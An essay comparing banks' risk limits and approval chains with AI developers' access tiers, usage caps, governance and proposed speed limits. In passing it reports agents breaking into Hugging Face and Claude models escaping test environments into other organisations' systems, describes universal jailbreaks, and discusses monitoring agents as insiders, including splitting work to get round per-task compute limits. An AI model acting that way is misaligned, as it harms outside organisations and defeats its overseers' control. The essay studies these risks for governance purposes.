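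Ziosi and colleagues also draw attention to how risk is defined, a choice that comes before any number. General risk management standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A bank's risk appetite uses the first definition. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the second, and this changes what counts as dealing with a risk. A bank can transfer a risk through insurance, or accept it and hold capital against the loss. They do not count either response as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm.

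## Release practice: access tiers and caps on how widely a model is used

A developer can reduce the danger from a model without changing the model, by choosing who may use it and how much. Banks make both choices about their clients. Before opening an account, a bank checks who the client is, who owns it and what it wants the account for, and looks more closely at clients that seem risky. The bank's credit officers then set a counterparty limit, which is the most it may have at stake with that client. A small company with an honest owner can pass the checks and still get a low limit.

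In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sorted some of their customers into access tiers, which determine who can use a given model, or certain functions of it, and under what conditions. These tiers work much like a bank's client approval. An equivalent of the counterparty limit is harder to find at the three companies.

### Three schemes in operation

Anthropic sells a single model under two names. Claude Fable is open to the public and has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. In the version Anthropic launched in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. More than 95% of Fable sessions never involved the older model, so the two products are equivalent for most purposes. Approved Mythos users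 gain the full model for the remaining few per cent, which includes the requests most useful to security teams and criminals.

Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it had begun in April for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* counts roughly 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic planned a separate exemption for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Approval therefore covers one kind of danger at a time, as a bank might approve a client for foreign exchange but not for derivatives. By November, organisations could apply through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude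 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The principle behind the vetting goes back to a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes with the history of its safety policy. Under the plan, the company would judge potential partners on their general trustworthiness and on whether their intended use was beneficial. The vetting would act as a "compensating control", an auditor's term for a safeguard that makes up for a weaker one elsewhere. The plan calls the vetting "enhanced due diligence", also banks' term for closer checks on risky clients, although the plan doesn't mention banks.

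Anthropic also monitors customers after it admits them. It keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A bank similarly watches the payments of clients it has already approved.

The June announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would remove a single partner, but after the launch the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and later restored them. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the suspension to directives from the US government. If so, it did not result from a limit Anthropic had set for itself.

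OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company then added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they work in cyber defence. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that the expansion was to cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that is trained for defensive work and has fewer restrictions.

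The terms for companies are the most detailed of the three. A company describes itself and its intended use on a form, and the person applying shows government-issued ID. OpenAI then approves specific accounts and access keys, which the company may give only to staff who need them and may not share or sell. The company must use them for defensive, authorised work and report any suspected misuse immediately. In a narrower tier for government work, a contractor may use its access to support the approved government mission but not to develop its own products.

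OpenAI also has the clearest rule on withdrawal. It may suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, or demand more documents before letting the customer continue. A bank can't act this quickly on money it has already lent. But ending access doesn't remove a working attack that the customer has already written with the model.

A customer that breaks the terms must also compensate OpenAI for claims by third parties, without the usual cap on the customer's liability. This protects OpenAI much better than it protects the third parties. That protection is limited to what the customer can pay, which in a catastrophe would be a small part of the damage.

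VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* adds that OpenAI may impose further restrictions where it can't see what customers are doing, such as when it has agreed not to store their data. Anthropic and OpenAI thus seem to agree that a developer still needs some view of what customers do with a model after approving them.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon first to a selected group of cyber defenders and later to everyone else. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced it on October 28 as Google's strongest model and particularly capable in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that with its guardrails off, the model scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them.

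Google planned to widen that group through its Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) had introduced in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Fairwind gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms that other software depends on. It launched with more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must track which employees use the model. The page's governance section doesn't explain how Google would remove a partner that broke these rules.

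Even so, the published conditions were an improvement. In July, Google had restricted an earlier cybersecurity model to governments and trusted partners without publishing selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

The restriction on Carbon lasted 13 days. On November 10, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Google, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article from the German technology site KIberblick, reports that Google delayed the wide release because it was taking part in voluntary testing by the US government and wanted to adjust the safeguards first.

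Flynn calls early access for defenders an "adaptation window", time in which they can fix their systems before attackers have the same tool. The window can reduce harm if defenders use the time to remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, even though it doesn't limit how many people eventually use the model. For example, KIberblick reports that the security company Wiz used Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to find a group of flaws known as php2shell on August 19, eight weeks before Argon's general release. Thirteen days is much shorter. It may be long enough to find a serious flaw, but many organisations take longer than that to install the fix.

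### Approval without an amount

None of these schemes has a published limit on how much an approved customer may use the model. OpenAI's terms specify who may use it and for what, but not how much. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 at $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million it produced (tokens are the pieces of text by which developers charge), with no stated maximum. This is like a bank approving a client and listing the products it may use without setting a credit limit.

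Leaving an approved user's volume of use uncapped is less careless than it would be at a bank. A lender can lose twice as much on a client that borrows twice as much, but a hospital's security team that scans twice as much of its own software is probably doing twice as much good. The main danger is a dishonest employee or a thief who gets the hospital's access keys. Rules about who holds the keys address that danger more directly than a cap on quantity would.

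A cap might still help after a theft. Suppose the hospital normally uses 5 million tokens a day and has a cap of 10 million. A thief who wants to attack many targets would soon reach the cap, and the sudden rise in use would be a warning. The hospital could ask for a temporary increase when it was unusually busy, much as the hypothetical bond trader could ask for a higher limit until Friday.

### The large exposures rule

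The strictest counterparty limit for banks is the Basel Committee's large exposures rule, which allows a bank to have no more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital at stake with any one counterparty. Tier 1 capital is the capital that absorbs losses most reliably, mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. The limit falls to 15% when both sides are global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. A bank in this group with $20 billion of Tier 1 capital could therefore have up to $5 billion at stake with an ordinary company and up to $3 billion with another member of the group.

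A bank must count several companies as one counterparty if one of them controls the others, or if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail. Otherwise a borrower could get around the limit by setting up subsidiaries. A bank that exceeds the limit has to tell its supervisor immediately and quickly bring its exposure back under the limit.

The ceiling is meant to ensure that the bank survives if the borrower fails, so it doesn't depend on how likely that failure is. A rule that doesn't require probabilities ought to appeal to AI developers, who can't estimate them well.

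The rule also requires two numbers that a developer doesn't have. The first is the most harm that one customer could do. A bank knows the most it can lose to a borrower because it knows how much it has lent. The second is an amount to compare that harm with. A bank uses its capital, but a developer's capital is the wrong scale for harm to people outside the company.

The ceiling on exposures between large banks is lower, at 15%, because regulators worry that the failure of one could spread to others. In AI, the equivalent would be many important organisations depending on the same model. Fairwind's partners include governments, hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications companies, and Google offers them a tool that writes repairs for their software. If the model behind it makes the same subtle mistake in every repair, the partners will all share a new weakness. Early access helps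 protect defenders from attackers, but it may also leave them more exposed to the model's mistakes. None of the three schemes has a rule like the 15% ceiling that would limit how much of a country's critical infrastructure could rely on any one model.

### Caps for safety and caps for capacity

An exposure cap limits how widely or intensively people use a model. AI companies impose many limits that look like exposure caps, and a simple way to classify them is by what would lead the company to raise them. A limit exists for reasons of cost or capacity if more computer chips or a larger payment would be enough, and for safety if the company would first want evidence about danger.

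Most rate limits, which restrict how often a customer may use a model, are commercial. Engadget reported in *Google's new Gemini 3 model arrives in AI Mode* that everyone could use Gemini 3 when it was released, but paying subscribers had higher limits. A fraudster could buy the higher limit as easily as anyone else.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is an even clearer case of a rollout staged because of capacity rather than danger, because the company explained its reasons. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until June 22, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic said it would restore the model to ordinary subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day.

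The restrictions on Mythos and Carbon were for safety, and they set conditions on who could use the models without capping the number of users. Glasswing's 200 organisations and Fairwind's 650 partners are counts of those admitted so far, like a bank's current number of borrowers, and both companies intended to admit more.

Capacity caps reduce exposure while they last, but they disappear when the company gets more chips, even if nobody has decided that wider use is safe. A board that relied on them would be letting chip supply determine part of its risk appetite.

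Limits on use inside the company are the least developed. For models that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive systems, Anthropic suggests that developers will probably need some combination of compartments, code review, monitoring and restrictions on internal use. It also notes that internal tools can be less restricted than customer products, and recommends that, once AI can automate research, even malicious insiders should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. These measures restrict what a model or an employee can reach, but they don't cap how many copies of the model may run or how much computing power those copies may use.

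OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, in effect capping it at zero. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored could also be the basis for a lasting cap. At that ratio, if a company set aside 10,000 chips for monitoring and allowed no unmonitored work, its models could use at most 50,000 chips for internal work. Anyone who wanted more would have to expand the monitoring first. OpenAI hasn't adopted such a rule, but one would be easy to check, and its purpose would clearly be safety.

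Measures of use have a great advantage over capability thresholds because they are additive, which the invented bank's VaR limits were not. Suppose a developer's board allows 100 billion tokens a month to be used without the normal safeguards. The developer gives 70 billion to its cybersecurity programme, 20 billion to its life sciences programme and 10 billion to internal testing. The head of the cybersecurity programme then divides the 70 billion among approved partners. If every partner stays within its share, so does the programme, and if every programme does, the company stays within the board's limit.

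So a developer could build a complete hierarchy of token limits, from the board down to a single customer. These limits would reliably control how much a model is used, but they would control harm only to the extent that harm grows with use. A million tokens used to check a hospital's software are far less dangerous than a million used to design a virus.

### Where harm grows with use, and where it doesn't

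Fraud fits the assumption well. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write 100,000 personal messages a day, and one recipient in 10,000 loses $500. The criminal takes $5,000 a day from ten victims. A limit of 20,000 messages a day reduces this to two victims and $1,000. The criminal's obvious response is to open five accounts, so the developer has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. The Basel Committee's rule on connected counterparties is meant to solve the same problem.

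A cap on volume also slows distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's answers, because collecting enough answers takes a great many requests. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it fears that the copies could reach the public without proper safeguards.

The assumption fails for attacks that need to succeed only once. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests studying historical precedents such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya. The Morris Worm was a program released by a student in 1988 that spread across the early internet. NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage around the world. Both programs spread by themselves, so someone who used a model to write a similar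 one would need the model only for the writing, and a limit on daily messages would hardly hinder them.

A cap on the number of users is more useful than a rate limit here, because it reduces the chance that such a person has access at all. Let *p* be the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe in a given year. If *n* users act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. While this risk is small, it is almost equal to *n* × *p*, so halving the number of users roughly halves it.

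The total risk also includes the risk that someone steals the model and uses the copy to cause a catastrophe. The table uses invented figures, with *p* at one in 100 million and the yearly risk from theft at 1%.

| Users | Risk from use | Risk from theft | Risk from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 63.2% | 1% | 63.6% |
| 50 million | 39.3% | 1% | 40.0% |
| 1 million | 1.00% | 1% | 1.99% |
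| 500,000 | 0.50% | 1% | 1.49% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |

Cutting users from 1 million to 500,000 halves the risk from use but lowers the total risk by only a quarter. Cutting them to 10,000 still leaves the total above 1%. Below that, a tighter cap would achieve almost nothing, and the developer should focus on preventing theft. A tighter cap would also achieve almost nothing if the developer had published the model's weights, because it can't recall them. Anthropic's policy treats the two risks separately, recommending that developers argue for safety against both misuse of their products and theft of the weights.

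At the top of the table, halving the number of users cuts the risk by less than half. A catastrophe is more likely than not with 100 million users, and there is still a 39% chance of one with 50 million. A cap works best when the risk from use is already fairly small.

The formula also assumes that users act independently, but often they don't. One person may discover a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, and publish it for everyone else. Testers in an external bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

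Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone publishes a jailbreak that makes every user 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. With 1 million users, the risk from use rises from 1% to about 7.2% (0.1 × 63.2% + 0.9 × 1%). Halving the number of users lowers that risk to about 4.4%, a reduction of only about two-fifths. Millions of customers who share one weakness are like a bank's connected borrowers, and counting them separately understates the company's risk.

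Users also differ greatly in how much danger they pose. Suppose that 1,000 of 1 million users account for all the danger. If the developer removes half of all users at random, it removes about 500 of the dangerous ones. If it vets everyone and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, only 100 remain, and it can keep nearly all of its honest customers. A first-come, first-served cap might do worse than random removal, because someone planning a profitable crime has more reason than most to join the queue early.

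This is probably the best argument for access tiers over exposure caps, and it fits what the companies have done. The argument depends on how good the vetting is. A dangerous user who would fail the vetting can try to steal access from someone who has passed, so the rules on keys, logins and staff at 200 or 650 partner organisations matter as much as the decision to admit them.

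## Governance documents: who may approve a trade and who may approve a model

Someone at an AI developer must decide whether to admit a partner, accept a set of safeguards or release a model. A bank puts in writing who may make each such decision and how large it may be. AI developers' governance documents also name decision-makers, but they usually don't set an amount that each may approve.

### How a large trade climbs the ladder

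At the invented bank, the head of the government bond desk could let a trader risk $65,000 per basis point instead of $50,000 until Friday. Suppose the pension fund instead offers the trader a much larger block of bonds, which would lose $300,000 for each basis point that rates move against her. On the earlier assumption that rates move against her by more than 20 basis points on only one day in 100, the block has a VaR of 20 × $300,000, or $6 million. Because VaR isn't additive, the block would probably add less than that to the totals for the desk, the division and the firm, but a cautious risk manager starts by assuming it adds the full $6 million.

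| Decision-maker | Limit | VaR before the trade | VaR after it, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the desk | $10 million | $7 million | $13 million |
| Head of the bond division | $60 million | $57 million | $63 million |
| Chief risk officer | $100 million | $90 million | $96 million |

The head of the desk can't approve the trade because it could take the desk over its limit, and the head of the division can't because it could take the division over its limit. The chief risk officer can approve it because the firm would still be at least $4 million under its limit. The approval would probably last a few days and require the desk to sell some of the bonds by a set date. If the firm had started at $97 million, the chief risk officer would have had to refuse the trade or take it to the board's risk committee.

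At each level, then, a manager may lend out unused room but can't create any. Risk managers from outside the division check the figures and the reasons, since the heads of the desk and the division both stand to gain from the trade. Most trades never reach the ladder at all. The trader can buy and sell all day below $50,000 per basis point without asking anybody. (Approval by the right person doesn't make an increase wise, as JPMorgan's in 2012 showed.)

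### The ladders at three developers

Under Anthropic's policy, company experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors.

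The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

A bank sends a request upward when the amount is too large for the person who received it, whereas Anthropic sends one upward when an argument about marginal risk, that competitors would do the same thing anyway, played a "major role" in the decision. The rule makes sense, because people under commercial pressure find that argument easy to believe. But if the chief executive and the officer concluded that a model posed a high risk and that its benefits justified the risk, without relying on what competitors would do, they would only have to inform the board. They also seem to be the people who judge whether the argument played a major role,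 since the policy contains no test for it.

The timing also differs from a bank's. Risk Reports aren't tied to releases, so the board may first read the full assessment of a model well after customers have started using it. In the meantime, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual development and deployment decisions. If the company starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

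Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and may review decisions, which the board may reverse. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company addressed its safety concerns. These powers apply whatever the argument for release, so they are broader than those under Anthropic's exception. They are weaker in one respect, because the committee has to step in on its own initiative, while at Anthropic a report under the exception can't go forward until the board and the trust approve it.

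Google DeepMind has been vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework stated that "appropriate" governance bodies would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. It gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which of them could refuse a release.

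### Whether any team has an allowance

None of these approval chains gives a team a set amount of risk that it may take without asking. Each model goes up the chain for a separate decision.

Anthropic's rules on when a model needs a new public risk analysis come closest to a bank's trading limits. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If the increase is not significant, the analysis can wait for the next Risk Report. In effect, staff may keep taking roughly the level of risk that the company has already analysed. But this allowance covers the company as a whole and sets no cap on total risk.

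A company's leaders should surely decide whether to release its most capable model. A bank wouldn't let a desk make a trade that could bankrupt it, however good the desk's record was. The case for delegation is stronger for routine decisions, such as relaxing a filter for one customer or giving an agent access to another database. A large developer presumably faces hundreds of these. If two people had to approve them all, they would either hold up the work or approve requests they hadn't read. More likely, staff make most of these decisions themselves, which means the company has delegated authority without recording how much.

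A developer could fix this without solving how to measure catastrophic risk, by setting limits on delegated authority in units it can count. It might let a team head give up to five outside organisations access to a restricted model, or use up to a billion tokens a month without the normal safeguards, and require more senior approval for anything larger.

### Who the risk officer answers to

The heightened standards in the OCC's *Appendix D to Part 30* protect a bank's risk managers from the people whose risks they judge. The table compares the standards' four conditions for an independent risk function with the provisions on the Responsible Scaling Officer in Anthropic's policy.

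| At a large US bank | At Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The board or its risk committee approves the risk framework | The board approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust |
| The risk chief has unrestricted access to the board | The officer and the chief executive send the board each approved Risk Report, but the policy grants no general right of access |
| The board or its risk committee decides on the risk chief's appointment and removal, and approves the pay | The policy doesn't specify who does this |
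| No front line executive oversees the risk function | The policy doesn't specify whom the officer answers to |

Anthropic may have settled the last two points privately, but outsiders can't rely on an arrangement they don't know about. Appointment and pay matter because a risk chief's most useful act is often to refuse something powerful colleagues want.

The OCC also expects a bank's risk managers to tell the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive over a risk, and about significant failures by the chief executive to follow the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer decide together, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it. This gives one person a lot of authority and makes the officer partly responsible for the decisions that an independent risk chief would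 criticise.

Anthropic has other ways for criticism to reach the board. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and the company updates the board on these reports every quarter. At least one director must receive any report about the officer's own conduct, but there is no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. About once a year, an outside firm or group checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

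The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. A review is compulsory when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare that the omitted information is important, so management can't avoid the review by calling its redactions minor. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, starting at about the time the board receives the report, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to receive the comments before the decision is made.

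The front line is harder to identify at an AI developer. A bank's front line includes its technology units, so by the same standard a safety team that builds a product's filters belongs to the front line, however much its members care about safety. The independent function would be a separate team that tests the filters, under a head whom product managers can't overrule.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. A risk chief with direct access to the board would have given staff someone else to tell, though that might not have prevented the break-in.

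### Authority handed to AI agents

Developers also delegate authority to their own models when they use them as agents inside the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

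To guard against misconduct by insiders, banks don't let traders confirm their own trades, and many require traders to take two consecutive weeks of leave so that whoever covers for them can discover hidden losses. An AI developer could similarly have a different model take over a long task partway through. Another copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it might share the first one's faults.

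Anthropic uses the word "insiders" for both people and AI systems. Under its plan for models that can automate AI research, it intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders of either kind. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use, and few banks' limits are as explicit about the chief executive.

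Monitoring can catch an agent that misuses its authority, but somebody still has to decide how much authority to give it. Suppose an agent may start any experiment that uses up to 100 chip-hours (one chip running for 100 hours, or 100 chips for one). An agent that wants 1,000 chip-hours can get them by starting ten experiments. If the company runs 500 agents and each starts one experiment, together they could use 50,000 chip-hours without any agent exceeding its authority. The hypothetical trader can't get around her limit by splitting a trade, because the limit applies to her whole position and not to each trade. Each agent would likewise need a limit on its total use, and the company would need another limit for all its agents combined.

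The consequence of a breach is the hardest part of the banking model to transfer to AI agents. A smaller bonus may make a trader more careful, but an agent has no bonus. The company can narrow the agent's permissions or retrain it, and it can hold the person who granted the permissions responsible, though that person may have had little idea what the agent would do. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

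OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs do not consider the agents' autonomy a sufficient defence. If the court agrees, developers will be responsible for their agents much as banks are for their traders, and will have a financial reason to record what they authorise those agents to do.

### Who stands above the board

Regulation limits the risk appetite a bank's board can choose. Supervisors can examine the bank's records and order changes, and capital rules require the bank to hold capital against its risks before any losses occur. Under the basic international standard, a bank that lends $100 million to an ordinary company needs at least $8 million of capital against the loan. If the bank's capital runs low, regulators can restrict its dividends and eventually close it.

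In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, narrowed their supervision by finalising standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Examiners may now pay less attention to a badly designed approval ladder that hasn't yet caused losses. But the capital rules remain, and AI developers have no equivalent. A developer that releases a more dangerous model doesn't have to set aside capital for the harm the model may do.

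#### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, about which outsiders otherwise learn little.

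New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the general deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office to oversee large developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks. But neither law sets a ceiling on risk or requires developers to seek state approval before releasing a model. The states can fine a developer that breaks its own rules, but the developer's board still decides what those rules allow.

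At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
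- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of the above

This is close to how the OCC organises a bank, with some people controlling risks, others checking on them, and directors hearing from both. The fourth layer would let the internal checkers report to the board without going through the chief executive, which Anthropic's published policy doesn't guarantee its Responsible Scaling Officer. However, the accord doesn't include a risk limit. A company could build all four layers without its board ever deciding how much risk was too much, and the auditors would then confirm that the controls worked as intended, however much risk they allowed.

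The accord also has no enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding" and has opposed new legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports that part of Trump's argument was practical. He argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. Bank examiners face a similar difficulty with trading books and risk models, so regulators station examiners full-time at the largest banks.

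Reactions to self-regulation were divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Pascal's view fits the bank comparison better, because an AI developer's owners, unlike a bank's, would not be the first to bear the losses and so have less reason to police themselves.

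#### A speed limit from outside

Some company leaders have asked for stricter rules than the government wants to impose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators resemble the examiners stationed at large banks, except that a bank can't refuse them.

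On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that OpenAI issued its own call for constraints on the most advanced models at about the same time.

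The fourth principle, which is the most like a bank limit, would require a developer to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

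Such a wait avoids most of the measurement problems that weaken capability thresholds, because days are easy to count and logs can record when a developer first used a model for research. The board also couldn't raise this limit, and AI developers have no limit like that at present. A regulator would still have to decide which models count as frontier models, who may grant an exception, and what happens to a company that starts early. The wait is only useful if people spend it testing the model and can act on what they find.

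The critics who are most afraid of AI think the proposal is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who need to stop but are offering to slow down slightly. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Over six generations, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add at most 84 days, and the proposed legal wait would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter in both cases because the company could keep using its older models for research.

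Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts Amodei's direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The dispute depends largely on how long it would take to learn how to make very capable AI safe. A domestic speed limit could provide much of the necessary time if a year or two of careful work is enough, but a wait of 90 days per model won't help much if it takes a decade.

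Others doubt Anthropic's motive. After the company raised the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic's six-week delay to its own training is some evidence against this, because competitors can use the time it loses, but six weeks is a small sacrifice.

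In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. Audits and risk assessments could have that effect, since they cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. The speed limit is less likely to, because it would bind the companies at the frontier and leave those behind free to catch up.

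Two of Amodei's positions also count against Sacks's charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting a federal law that lets states go further in most areas and under which compliance doesn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking shelter from regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, much as the OCC's heightened standards exempt most small banks. The charge would look stronger if Anthropic supported a final bill that dropped these provisions.

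## Theory: adding up catastrophic risks

Only some of a bank's risks add up. Positions that depend on a single market price can be summed, but the VaR of desks and divisions can't simply be added together, and regulators have had to write rules for combining them. An AI developer could use some of the same arithmetic, but it would have to add up something other than money.

### What adds up at a bank

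The government bond trader's risk of $50,000 per basis point is easy to add to other traders' risks. If a colleague on her desk stands to lose $30,000 per basis point from the same move, the desk stands to lose $80,000. If the colleague would instead gain $30,000, the desk stands to lose $20,000. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, one of its methods for calculating the capital a bank needs for trading, requires this netting. Two interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones) with the same rate and size but opposite directions net to zero.

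The bank cannot simply add positions that depend on different prices. Instead, it multiplies each position by a prescribed market move and combines the results using prescribed correlations, which measure how closely prices move together. Two positions that would lose *a* and *b* have a combined figure of √(*a*² + *b*² + 2ρ*ab*), where ρ is the correlation. For losses of $40 million and $30 million with a correlation of 0.5, the combined figure is $60.8 million, compared with $70 million from simple addition.

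Correlations can change in a crisis, so the bank repeats the calculation with higher and lower values and uses the largest total. Raising ρ by a quarter, to 0.625, increases the total in the example to $63.2 million. Lower correlations matter when a bank relies on one position to offset another. If the $30 million position is a bet in the opposite direction, the two combine to $36.1 million when ρ is 0.5, but to $40 million when it is 0.375, the same as with no hedge.

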